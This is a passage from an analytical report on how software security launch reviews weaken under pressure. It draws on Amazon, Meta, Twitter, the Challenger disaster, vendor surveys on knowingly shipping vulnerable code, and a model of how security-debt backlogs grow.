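Even a low flaw rate produces many vulnerabilities when the volume of code is high. If a company merges 10,000 changes a month and 0.5 percent introduce a vulnerability, reviewers have 50 new ones to find. If AI doubles the number of changes, the rate would have to fall to 0.25 percent to keep that number at 50.

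### The dispute over Amazon's approval rules

Some companies may respond by asking for more human review. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The report followed four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week, including a six-hour outage. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement and said in a public statement that reports of new approval rules were false.

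The two sides also disagree about the cause. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

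Roytburg also cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. That friction might not include senior sign-off, so the report and Amazon's denial can both be true. The incidents were outages rather than security breaches. The episode is decent evidence that a large company reconsidered its safeguards for important changes, but weak evidence that it added an approval rule for AI-assisted ones.

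Requiring a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted change would create its own capacity problem. Senior engineers are a small part of the workforce, and they would soon have more changes than they could review. They would then have to delay the work or approve it with less care.

### Meta's automated risk review

For years, human assessors at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had to approve new features before they reached users. They mainly reviewed privacy and "integrity", which covers problems such as violent content and falsehoods. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, citing internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments.

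Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then checks its own compliance with those requirements. Human review is still available for new kinds of risk or when a team asks for it, but it is no longer the default.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. But according to the documents Allyn and Bond saw, the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and users in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

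Meta had a real capacity problem. Its chief compliance and privacy officer, Protti, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts often spent hours on standard forms before a review could start. If Meta automated 90 percent of its reviews, the same staff could handle ten times as many requests. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company can't have speed and quality at this scale without more AI, though she wanted humans to check the systems.

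Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, also saw room for automation but warned that self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. He pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta doesn't primarily judge them on privacy.

A company can automate risk assessment without letting product teams verify the results themselves. For example, the system could block a feature's release until an independent person had confirmed the safeguards. Meta instead gave product teams more authority, and Huang reported in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* that privacy teams would have less power to delay launches. This moves Meta towards self-certification, which weakens the launch review even if the AI assesses risks as well as the people it replaced.

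In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). The company planned to have AI review low-risk updates, with humans auditing them afterwards, and keep human reviewers for high or novel risks. Because such an audit happens after launch, it can improve the system but can't protect people who used the feature before the audit.

By March 2026, Meta had extended the programme to security as well as privacy and safety. Protti described a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default", with AI usually doing a first pass and experts checking its accuracy. He reported that the system finds risks earlier and applies standards more consistently, but he gave no error rates, which matter at Meta's scale. For example, if Meta automated 90 percent of 20,000 reviews a year, 18,000 would go through the automated process.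 If 1 percent of those needed a human reviewer, Meta would miss 180 a year.

### Can faster releases be safer?

There is a good case that small, frequent releases improve safety. A reviewer can understand a change of 50 lines more easily than one of 50,000, and if something breaks, the team knows where to look and can quickly undo the change. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, has repeatedly found that teams which deploy more often tend to have fewer failed deployments and recover from them sooner.

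The queue model supports the same conclusion. If a company splits each review into ten parts that each take a tenth of the effort, capacity rises from 10 to 100 a week and requests rise from 9.5 to 95. The reviewers are as busy as before, but the average wait falls from two weeks to 0.2 weeks. In practice the gain is smaller, because a reviewer has to relearn how the product works for each part, and some problems are visible only when the parts are combined.

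Automation can also strengthen enforcement. An automated check can block code with a critical flaw even when a human reviewer might be too tired or too worried about annoying a senior manager to do so. According to the BSIMM research described earlier, automation has helped enforced checkpoints spread, although many companies that have checkpoints still don't enforce them.

However, DORA's findings are mostly about reliability. People usually notice a failed deployment because the service slows down or stops. A security flaw may disrupt nothing until an attacker finds it, so a team can have an excellent deployment record while shipping vulnerable code. Good management may also explain both speed and reliability, in which case releasing more often wouldn't by itself make a badly run team safer.

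The safety a company gains from automated checks also depends on the kind of flaw. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 security-related submissions among more than 33,000 AI-generated pull requests. Recurring weaknesses included injection, where a program runs an attacker's input as a command, and path traversal, where a request reaches files outside the intended folder. Scanners are fairly good at finding these flaws because the flaws often follow recognisable patterns in the code.

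Scanners are less reliable when the code does what its author intended but the intention was wrong. Suppose a website shows customers their invoices, and any signed-in customer can read a stranger's by changing the invoice number in the web address. Each line of code may look normal, and a scanner without rules for who should see which invoice has nothing to flag. Automated tools often overlook missing permission checks like this one, unsafe default settings, and components that are secure separately but not together.

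Threat modelling is meant to find such mistakes, and Lipner and Howard reported that the members of Microsoft's central security team agreed it was the most valuable part of their process. This was an opinion based on experience, and the tools of 2005 were much weaker than today's. But Microsoft's later guidance for agile teams still described threat modelling as hard to automate. AI reviewers may change that, since they can read design documents as well as code, but the studies of AI review described above measured its effect on workload, not how many design flaws it catches.

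## Exceptions, softened criteria and who has the final say

Suppose a reviewer does find the invoice flaw, which lets customers read one another's invoices. The launch is nine days away, and the fix will take three weeks because several parts of the product look up invoices in the same way. The product team can ask for an exception, which would let it launch on time without hiding the flaw or defying the reviewer.

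### How one exception becomes permanent

The late discovery has already weakened the reviewer's position. Threat modelling could have exposed the flaw months earlier, when fixing it would not have delayed the launch. Microsoft advised teams to settle exception requests as early in development as possible. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of industry studies, suggests that late advice is a common problem. Developers complain that security advice arrives too late or without enough context to act on. Security specialists find it hard to get developers to act on findings delivered through formal ticketing systems or infrequent meetings.

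The team writes on the request form that the spring launch depends on this feature and that an attacker would need a valid account. Both statements are true, but they leave out that one customer could copy everybody's invoices. In a strong gate, the reviewer describes the harm, and the team has to list the fixes it rejected. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, imposed a similar rule on Twitter in 2022. The order, attached to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), required Twitter to record each safeguard it had decided not to use, and why, when a new product posed a material risk to users' data.

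To make the request easier to approve, the team offers a compensating control: no account may open more than 100 invoices a day. This would slow down a curious customer, but accounts are free, so an attacker with 500 of them could copy 50,000 invoices a day, or a million in 20 days. In a strong review, someone tries the attack with the control switched on. That test would probably lead the team to replace the consecutive invoice numbers with long random ones, which an attacker can't guess.

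The vice president responsible for the launch then receives the request, reads "low likelihood, mitigated" and signs a risk acceptance. A better signatory would be someone who isn't responsible for the launch date and has read the reviewer's own account. The company can also limit how much risk any one executive may accept, as a bank limits the loans a branch manager can approve.

The signed form has no expiry date. After the launch the team starts on its next feature, and the engineer who understood the flaw changes jobs. An expiry date would help only if the company enforced it, since the team can ignore a reminder. Switching off the feature or blocking the team's next release would give the team a reason to finish the fix.

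Six months later, another team builds a page for pharmacy receipts by copying the invoice code. Its reviewer finds the same flaw, and the team points out that the company has already approved it. The receipts reveal what medicines people take, and the new page has no daily limit, so the old approval is a poor basis for judging the new risk. Under a strong gate, reviewers judge the second request separately and treat the repeated flaw as a reason to fix the shared code.

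### When exceptions become routine

A company that grants three exceptions a month will have 18 open at any time if each lasts six months. If none expires, it will have 72 after two years and 36 more each year after that. If each open exception has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 30 percent with 18 open and about 77 percent with 72.

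No executive accepted the combined risk of 77 percent, because each signed form covered a risk of only 2 percent. One remedy is to cap the number of open exceptions, so that a team at the cap has to wait for an old exception to close before it can get a new one. A cap also limits how many ways flaws can combine. The invoice flaw might look tolerable alone, and so might a help desk that resets passwords for callers who can quote a recent invoice number. Together they let an attacker take over accounts.

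The case for granting exceptions is still strong. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), an economic model of bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), treats shipping with some flaws as a normal trade-off, because testing is expensive and can't reproduce everything that users and attackers will do.

The earlier launch example supports this view for small flaws. In that example, a 30-day delay cost the industry as a whole about $15 million in profit. A flaw that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $2 billion breach has an expected cost to everyone of only $2 million. Holding the launch for that flaw would do more harm than good, unless the $2 billion excluded some harm to customers or strangers.

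A gate without exceptions would also encourage evasion. A team that can't meet a criterion or ask for an exception may decide not to run the test that would reveal the problem. Even teams that are willing to comply sometimes need more time. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* describes large companies that know the fix but struggle to install it because their systems depend on one another and can't easily go offline.

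This is a good argument for allowing exceptions, but it assumes that somebody compares the risk with the delay each time. If reviewers approve all 60 requests they receive in two years, they probably aren't making that comparison, although teams may have learned not to submit requests that would be rejected. The share of exceptions that teams close on time is less ambiguous evidence.

Public data on either measure are scarce. Black Duck's scorecard counts the companies that track exceptions, but not how many exceptions they refuse or close. Much of the other research relies on interviews, which can show why people ask for exceptions but not how often they get them. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), for example, draws on interviews with 19 specialists at 12 German companies and cautions that its sample is too small to generalise from statistically or to prove causes.

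### Softer criteria

A team doesn't need an exception if the company loosens the criteria so that the flaw no longer violates them. This is harder to detect than granting many exceptions, because the number of exceptions falls and the review appears to be working better.

The simplest way is to lower the flaw's severity rating. If the bug bar blocks only critical and important flaws, the team can argue that the invoice flaw is moderate because an attacker needs an account. This argument can be honest, since some widely used scales give a lower score to attacks that require an account. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* instead uses an engineering definition of severity, based on the worst effect a defect could have. Under that definition, the need for an account makes an attack less likely but no less severe. A company can reasonably use either scale, provided it chooses before it knows which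 flaws would block a launch.

An observer can compare each flaw's rating when reviewers found it with its rating at launch. New evidence should raise some ratings and lower others. If 18 of the 20 changes in the last two weeks before launch are reductions, the deadline is a more likely explanation than new evidence, unless reviewers deliberately set their first ratings high. Microsoft recommended that teams rate bugs against the final review's standard throughout development, because otherwise the review might reopen many of them.

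Microsoft also required online services to score at least a B for security to pass. A grade like this is easy to understand, but a company can soften the requirement by changing how it calculates the score, without changing the pass mark.

A company can also narrow its definition of a security flaw. For example, it might decide that invoice numbers are secret and that anyone who has one is entitled to see the invoice, so software that shows it to them is working as designed. Microsoft left the term "security boundary" undefined, which allowed such arguments. AI safety frameworks also allow them when a lab can reinterpret the terms.

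Finally, the company can exempt a whole product from review by calling it an internal tool, an experiment or a beta, even if millions of people use it. The FTC's order made this harder for Twitter by requiring a written explanation for every new product that the company considered free of material risk. An outsider could then pick out the implausible explanations.

Some release gates leave security out of scope from the start. Log4j is a free component that many programs use to record events. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in it that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Releasing a new version of Log4j required roughly three favourable votes from project members. *More Secure Software Development via Cultural Analysis* (2026) rejected the explanation that the voters had known too little, because the two leading contributors had both taken part.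 The vote was about whether the software worked as intended, with some attention to licences and tests, and nobody expected it to catch vulnerabilities. Log4j is an open-source project with no sales target, so this case is evidence about the scope of gates and offers little evidence about competitive pressure.

### Moving the decision to the product side

Reviewers can keep strict criteria and still be overruled. If executives side with the product team in nine escalations out of ten, a reviewer learns that escalating takes a week of argument and usually fails. The reviewer then accepts compromises they would once have escalated. Escalations become less frequent, so reviewers and product teams appear to agree more than they do.

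Reporting lines can have the same effect. When the head of security reports to the head of product, the person who sets the reviewer's pay is also responsible for the launch date. Moving security under the chief executive or the legal department weakens that pressure, although reviewers outside the product group may hear about new products later and understand them less well.

Pay tied to launches gives a manager an even stronger reason to hurry than the company has. Suppose a manager earns a $40,000 bonus for launching this quarter, and skipping the rest of the review to do so raises the chance of a serious breach by five percentage points. The manager would lose $400,000 in future earnings if blamed for a breach, but has only a 50 percent chance of still being in the job when it is discovered. The expected personal loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $400,000, or $10,000, so the manager gains $30,000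 on average by launching without finishing the review.

Companies sometimes respond by holding back bonuses and cancelling them if something goes wrong. In this example, putting the whole bonus at risk adds only 0.05 × $40,000, or $2,000, to the expected loss. No longer tying the bonus to the launch date would have a much larger effect. The figures are invented, and how strongly launch bonuses affect real security decisions is an open question.

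Self-certification moves the decision furthest, to the builders. It can work for routine changes, and aviation regulators delegate part of aircraft certification to manufacturers' own staff. But builders can honestly misjudge their own work. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers watched 14 developers work with AI coding assistants. Twelve put no security requirements in their first prompts, and several were satisfied with code that contained vulnerabilities. One developer said he wouldn't have accepted the same code in his job, so the study's low stakes may explain part of the result. Another blamed executives who push AI tools without understanding the risks.

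### Did Twitter engineers certify their own work?

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and within about two weeks a company lawyer posted an anonymous warning on an internal message channel. The lawyer expected managers to press engineers to release changes that would cause major incidents. According to Legal Dive, the lawyer urged engineers to seek ethics advice, or contact a group that supports whistleblowers, if anyone pressed them to self-certify that they met the privacy requirements in the FTC's order.

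News reports differ on whether self-certification had begun. *Twitter lawyer to employees fearing a FTC crackdown over privacy violations* (Gallagher and Wagner, 2022) said the company would ask engineers to do it in future. The Verge, as quoted in Techdirt's *Does Twitter Have Any Employees Left*, reported that the legal department was already asking, citing the lawyer's note and one unnamed employee. The reports are good evidence that a Twitter lawyer expected self-certification, but weak evidence that any engineer signed such a certificate or that a product launched because of one.

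Sworn testimony provides better evidence that the launch review itself weakened. The test case was Twitter Blue, a subscription that sold the blue check mark Twitter had previously used to show that it had verified an account. Twitter launched it in November 2022, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) quotes several former managers on what happened:

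- Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer, testified that the security and privacy review departed from the company's own process so that it could keep pace with the product team.
- Andrew Sayler, the director of security engineering, testified that some of his team's recommendations went unheeded, including measures against people who bought a check mark to impersonate someone else.
- Lea Kissner, the chief information security officer, testified that Musk insisted on launching immediately, and that layoffs and cost-cutting had effectively dismantled some protections, including some related to launch reviews.

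Twitter suspended the service a day after launch, when fake accounts appeared. The reviewers had predicted the main problem but couldn't prevent it.

It isn't clear who approved the launch. Swift (2024) reports in *Musk's conduct in spotlight of US FTC privacy probe of X* that when an FTC lawyer asked Sayler who had made the final decision, he said he didn't know but guessed that it was either an engineer on the product team or Musk. A working sign-off process would have recorded who approved it. Musk had taken personal charge of the privacy and security programme, and when a security manager asked where to report incidents, he told them to "just go straight to me". Reviewers who objected to the launch could therefore appeal only to Musk, who was demanding it.

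Security staff kept more power when they controlled something that Musk's allies needed. Musk asked them to give a journalist full access to Twitter's systems, and they arranged for other employees to look things up instead. They had less success when Musk ordered servers moved quickly between data centres in December. Company policy forbade moving servers that still held data, but staff had too little time to design a process that complied, and the servers were moved without being wiped.

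The Department of Justice was arguing against the company in court, and some of its witnesses had resigned over these events. Still, they testified under oath, and their accounts support one another. The filing's account of Musk's conduct describes rushed and weakened reviews but does not mention self-certification.

X Corp., as the company is now called, maintains that it has never violated the order. Its petition to end the order cites an outside assessor, FTI Consulting, which found the required programme in place between May 2023 and May 2025, a period that began six months after Twitter Blue's launch. The order gave Twitter until 22 November 2022 to set up the programme, so the hurried review earlier that month didn't necessarily break the new rules. The FTC (2026) has asked for public comment on the petition.

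### Normalization of deviance

Twitter's reviewers knew they were losing, but in other organisations everyone involved may believe a weakened review is as strict as ever. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), her book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

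Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas damaged the rings, which the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers examined the damage, and NASA formally accepted the risk and launched again. Engineers also tried repairs, such as a heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, these repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. Astronomy adds that staff followed every prescribed procedure.

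NASA compared new damage with the damage it had last accepted rather than with the original design. If each decision allows damage 10 percent worse than the one before, ten decisions allow damage 2.6 times as bad, though no single step looks large. Vaughan called this "an incremental descent into poor judgment", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

The wording of the criteria also softened. Challenger's launch was much colder than any before it, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had at first advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how "a no-go below 53°F" became "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness". The second wording sets no minimum temperature, so a manager can't hold a launch to it.

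### What 20 safe launches prove

The statistical mistake is to treat a run of launches without a disaster as proof that the deviation is safe. Suppose a company has launched 20 products with similar exceptions and had no breach. If each launch has the same independent chance of a breach, the probability of such a run is:

| True chance of a breach per launch | Probability of 20 launches without one |
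|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |

Twenty clean launches in a row make a 20 percent breach rate very unlikely, but a 10 percent rate is still plausible, since it would produce such a run about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). By the usual 5 percent standard, the company would need 29 clean launches to rule out a 10 percent rate and 299 to rule out a 1 percent rate.

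Clean launches provide some reassurance. If a manager at first thought breach rates of 1 percent and 10 percent equally likely, 20 clean launches should reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 13 percent. The manager should then expect a breach in about 2.2 percent of future launches, which is more than twice the lower rate.

In security, even this is too optimistic, because a company may not know that a launch has led to a breach. If breaches take six months to discover and the 20 launches were spread evenly over the past year, only about ten are old enough for a breach to have been discovered. If each launch has a 10 percent chance of leading to a breach, the company has a 35 percent chance of ten clean launches. The risk also changes as attackers learn about a flaw, so last year's launches may be a poor guide to next year's.

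Some of NASA's earlier shuttle flights returned with damaged O-rings. The damage was a warning, but managers counted those flights as successes because the crews came home. A software company makes the same mistake if it records "no breach" after a customer reports being able to read other people's invoices.

### Was Challenger really an honest mistake?

Vaughan found that nobody involved in the Challenger launch decision had broken the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises the older view she opposed, held by the Rogers Commission (the presidential inquiry) and the press, that NASA managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode engineers who objected the night before the launch.

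The engineers' objections are the main problem for Vaughan's account, because they show that not everyone shared the belief in safety. Thiokol's managers reversed the company's advice after NASA challenged it, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The Rogers Commission also found that NASA had placed a formal launch constraint on the joint and then waived it for six flights in a row. The waivers fit either account, because they followed procedure, as Vaughan's predicts, but each one also required someone to sign it.

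The two explanations are compatible. Schedule pressure and years of accepted damage both help explain why the managers required the engineers to prove that the launch was dangerous, instead of having to prove themselves that it was safe. The engineers didn't have enough data to prove that it was dangerous.

Another weakness is that Vaughan started from a disaster. Organisations accept many deviations that never hurt anyone, and a study of one failure can't show how often this kind of drift ends badly. In a later preface she describes a similar decision process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, but a second disaster at the same agency can't show this either.

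What a company should change depends on which explanation is right. If managers knowingly override reviewers, the reviewers need more power. If the reviewers have come to share the managers' confidence, they won't use more power, so the company needs someone from outside the team to compare each new exception with the original criterion instead of the last exception. If the original criterion turns out to be too strict, the company can rewrite it, preferably when no launch is waiting.

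## Known flaws that ship: surveys and security debt

Companies rarely publish the exceptions they grant, so outsiders have to estimate how often known flaws ship. They have two imperfect sources, both from security vendors, which commission surveys of people who build and protect software and scan their customers' code. Of the two, only surveys can provide evidence that someone knew about a flaw before launch. Scans are better for measuring how long flaws stay open, but they don't show whether an executive accepted the risk or the team forgot.

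### Do three in four companies knowingly ship flaws?

The most widely quoted figure comes from Checkmarx, which sells code-scanning tools. Its *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) reports that 75 percent of organisations knowingly deploy vulnerable code, down from 81 percent a year earlier. For the report, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,350 developers, application security managers and chief information security officers (CISOs) in 14 countries in March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three-Quarters of Firms Knowingly Ship Vulnerable Code* (2026), the 75 percent combines respondents who said their organisation "often" knowingly deployed vulnerable code with those who said "sometimes".

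Some coverage highlights a figure of 30 percent instead. CSO Online's *Enterprises know AI-generated code is vulnerable; they’re shipping it anyway* (2026) gives both, and they don't conflict. The 75 percent is the share who ship known flaws at all, while the 30 percent is the share who chose one particular reason, the hope that nobody would find the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs, Report Finds* lists five reasons:

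| Reason for deploying vulnerable code | Share |
|---|---|
| Believed that compensating controls reduced the risk enough | 30% |
| Hoped nobody would discover the flaw | 30% |
| Had to meet a business, feature or security deadline | 27% |
| Found the flaw too difficult or slow to fix | 27% |
| Detected the flaw only after deployment | 27% |

The shares add up to 141 percent, so people could choose more than one reason. The last reason doesn't describe knowingly shipping a flaw, because the team hadn't found the flaw when it shipped. If the percentages refer to the whole sample, and everyone who chose that reason chose no other, the share who knowingly ship flaws would fall from 75 to 48 percent. The true share is probably well above 48 percent, since many of those people presumably chose other reasons too.

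A working exceptions process relies on belief in a compensating control. A company whose reviewers tested the control, recorded the exception and set an end date would still count towards the 75 percent. So would a company that shipped a trivial flaw, because the figure doesn't specify severity. But some of these controls may be listed on the request form without being in place. Palo Alto Networks' *An Inside Look into ASPM* reports that only 17 percent of organisations can deploy a compensating control within a day, so a team that finds a flaw the day before a launch usually has no time to add one.

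The people who hoped nobody would find the flaw are better evidence of erosion, since no reviewer could properly grant an exception for that reason. They make up about 23 percent of the whole sample, if only those who admitted to shipping vulnerable code answered the question about reasons, and that figure is more worrying than the 75 percent even though it is much smaller.

"Often" and "sometimes" also describe very different companies. A company that ships a known flaw in one of every hundred launches could honestly answer "sometimes". In Checkmarx's *Just Launched*, 32 percent of developers said "often", the highest share of the three groups, so most of the 75 percent must have answered "sometimes". The pattern was similar in the 2025 survey, where 32 percent of respondents in Europe and 24 percent in North America chose "often", according to Security Informed.

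The fall from 81 to 75 percent may not be a real improvement. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 2025 survey covered about 1,500 people in nine countries, split almost evenly among the three jobs, while the 2026 survey covered 14 countries. Answers vary by job. In 2026, 11 percent of CISOs said their organisation had gone a year without a breach, compared with 1 percent of application security managers, so a different mix of jobs or countries could shift the total by several points. The change from 2024 to 2025 is also unclear. Cybersecurity Dive says the 81 percent was up from two-thirds in 2024, but the summary of Checkmarx's announcement says it was "up from 91% in 2024", which is impossible because 91 is higher than 81.

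Another difficulty is that a company can knowingly ship only the flaws it has found, so one with no scanner can truthfully say it has never done so. Among organisations that rated their security as "highly mature", 42 percent often shipped vulnerable code. Checkmarx treats this as overconfidence, but it could also mean that these organisations scan more and so know about more of their flaws.

In Checkmarx's survey, *The Future of Application Security in the Era of AI*, 14 percent of organisations with little AI-written code often shipped vulnerable code, compared with 47 percent of those where AI wrote more than four-fifths of their code. The share rose at every step in between. AI may be the cause, but a company in a hurry is likely both to use more AI and to skip more fixes, which could also explain the pattern.

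### What pressure on security chiefs shows

The survey found that 95 percent of CISOs felt pressure to suppress or delay compliance-related security issues when a business deadline was at stake, and 47 percent felt it frequently. The survey can't establish that this pressure led to the 75 percent, although Infosecurity Magazine presents it that way. The 95 percent includes CISOs who felt pressure, whether or not they gave in. Some compliance issues, such as a late report to an auditor, also have little to do with product flaws.

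Even so, the result is relevant to the gate, because a reviewer who expects an argument over every serious finding may start to report fewer. The survey's closest measure of the gate itself is a question about what happens when developers fail to fix a flaw. A third of the developers said it led to blocked releases, slightly fewer than the 37 percent who said it affected their performance reviews. Some of the other two-thirds may still work at companies with a working gate, since a developer who always fixes flaws on time never has a release blocked.

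### Deadlines, revenue and company size

Hulme (2025) reports a much higher figure than 27 percent from a survey that asked directly about deadlines. Of 250 IT and security leaders in the United States and Canada, all at companies with 250 to 1,000 employees, 62 percent said they had knowingly released vulnerable applications to meet deadlines. Cypress Data Defense, which provides security services, sponsored the survey. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, because the Cypress survey combined the act and the motive in one statement, while Checkmarx let people choose from a list of reasons. With a sample of 250, sampling error could also shift the result by about six points either way.

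In The Daily Upside's *Double Whammy*, Cypress co-founder Aaron Cure said that companies put deadlines and sales goals ahead of security. He recommended spending more on application security by hiring people or outsourcing the work, a service Cypress sells. The survey's least self-serving result, reported in *Survey Surfaces Multiple Persistent DevSecOps Challenges*, is that only 36 percent of respondents said their organisation involved security when planning an application. The other organisations are more likely to discover design flaws late.

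In 2021, before AI coding tools were common, a survey by Osterman Research found that about four in five development teams knowingly released vulnerable applications.

The best recent survey on severity comes from Chainguard, which sells software components it keeps free of known flaws. The IT Nerd's *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (2026) reports the survey's results from 1,300 security leaders. At companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 66 percent said their organisation knowingly left high or critical vulnerabilities unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27 percent at companies with less than $250 million. Among larger organisations, 46 percent named competing revenue priorities as a barrier to patching and 48 percent disruption to operations, while smaller companies more often had trouble testing patches.

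Large companies aren't necessarily more careless, because having more software could explain the whole gap. If every company knowingly left 3 percent of its serious flaws unpatched, a company with 10 serious flaws would have a 26 percent chance of leaving at least one, and a company with 35 would have a 66 percent chance. The question also concerns patching, which mostly happens after launch, so the answers show willingness to live with serious flaws, not whether a gate failed.

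All these sponsors profit when companies worry about unfixed flaws. That gives them a reason to choose broad questions and alarming headlines, though Checkmarx did publish a fall in its main figure. The surveys consistently show that knowingly shipping flaws is common, but not how many launches it affects or how often a reviewer with the power to stop the launch objected.

### What security debt means

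A flaw that ships today may still be there in five years. Such flaws are usually called security debt. The term comes from "technical debt", the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 comparison of hurried code to a loan. The company gets its product sooner, and the interest is the extra work that untidy code adds to every later change. Researchers tend to use "security debt" broadly, for any shortcut in design, code or upkeep that leaves a system less secure than it should be. This includes a missing threat model, or a signing key that Microsoft should have replaced years before attackers used it.

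Security debt is less predictable than a loan, whose payments are known in advance. An unfixed flaw may cost nothing for years and then cost a fortune in a week. Customers may bear most of that cost, even though they never agreed to take on the debt.

Veracode defines security debt more narrowly, as known flaws that have stayed open for more than a year, so a computer can count it. If the team in the earlier example never fixed its invoice flaw, the flaw would become debt after a year, provided someone had recorded it. A design mistake that no scanner or tester reported would not count, however dangerous it was. Critical debt consists of flaws in that group that are both severe and highly exploitable.

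| Veracode's measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with security debt | 74% | 82% |
| Organisations with critical debt | 50% | 60% |
| Applications with security debt | 42% | 49% |
| Flaws that are both severe and likely to attract attackers | 8.3% | 11.3% |
| Half-life of flaws | 252 days | 243 days |

The half-life, the time teams take to close half of their flaws, fell by nine days while security debt became more common. Both can happen if the number of flaws teams find grows faster than their repair speed, and Veracode lists better detection among the likely causes of the rise in debt. Some of the increase may be old flaws that companies have only just found, which is better than not knowing about them.

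Veracode's data cover 1.6 million applications and 141 million findings, far more than any survey, and don't depend on anyone's willingness to admit fault. Some developers had scanned the wrong folder and then the right one, which made thousands of flaws seem to appear and then vanish. Veracode excluded the largest of these events, which made up only 0.01 percent of the total but more than a tenth of all closures. However, the applications belong mostly to organisations that chose to use Veracode's scanner, and some long-lived "flaws" may be false alarms that nobody needed to fix.

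The share of organisations with security debt is a crude measure, because one old flaw in one application is enough for an organisation to count. A company with 500 applications will almost always have one. The share of applications with debt, 49 percent, better indicates how widespread the problem is within a company.

Datadog (2026), another vendor, sells tools for monitoring online services. It found that 87 percent of organisations had at least one known exploitable vulnerability in their deployed services. These vulnerabilities were publicly known, but a company that never checked its components may not have known it was running one.

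The scans also cast doubt on how quickly Checkmarx's survey respondents said they fix flaws. Almost a third of organisations said they fixed fewer than half of their flaws within 90 days, which implies that about two-thirds fixed at least half. In Veracode's data, fixing half of the flaws takes 243 days. A few applications with enormous backlogs could raise Veracode's figure, and survey respondents may have counted only the flaws they considered important. But many of them probably also overestimated how quickly their teams work.

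### How a backlog builds up

A simple model shows how debt accumulates. Let n be the number of new flaws a team adds each month and r its fix capacity, the share of open flaws it closes in a month. A backlog of B flaws stops growing when the team closes as many as it adds, or r × B = n. The backlog therefore settles at

B = n / r

For a team that starts with no open flaws and adds 100 a month, the results are:

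| Fix capacity per month | Backlog settles at | Time to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 2,273 flaws | 15 months |
| 10% | 1,000 flaws | 7 months |
| 16.2% | 617 flaws | 4 months |

If AI tools double the number of new flaws, each of these backlogs eventually doubles too, unless fix capacity also doubles. The backlogs grow gradually, so a company may not notice for a while. A team with a 4.4 percent fix capacity would see less than half of the increase in the first year.

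In this model, the backlog grows for a time and then levels off, because closing a constant percentage of a larger backlog means closing more flaws. Veracode argues that the backlog "inevitably grows" when teams find flaws faster than they fix them and fix capacity stays flat, but it would grow without limit only if a team could close no more than a fixed number each month. A team that closes 80 flaws a month and adds 100 would see its backlog grow by 20 a month indefinitely, as an overloaded review team's queue does. Most teams are probably somewhere between these two cases, since a manager can usually find a few more hours for a growing backlog but can't keep doing so.

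The size of the backlog depends heavily on r, and Veracode gives two figures for a typical value. The text of its report puts monthly fix capacity at around 10 percent for median organisations. Its chart of individual applications gives nine values, from 0.0 to 16.2 percent, which appear to divide the applications into ten equal groups. If so, the median application closes 4.4 percent of its flaws each month, and one that closes 10.6 percent does better than four-fifths of the others.

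The text refers to organisations and the chart to applications, which may explain part of the difference. Veracode advises companies with heavy debt to raise their fix capacity from below 5 percent to above 10 percent within two quarters, which fits the chart better than the text. The ages of open flaws are a more independent check.

### Flaws that nobody fixes

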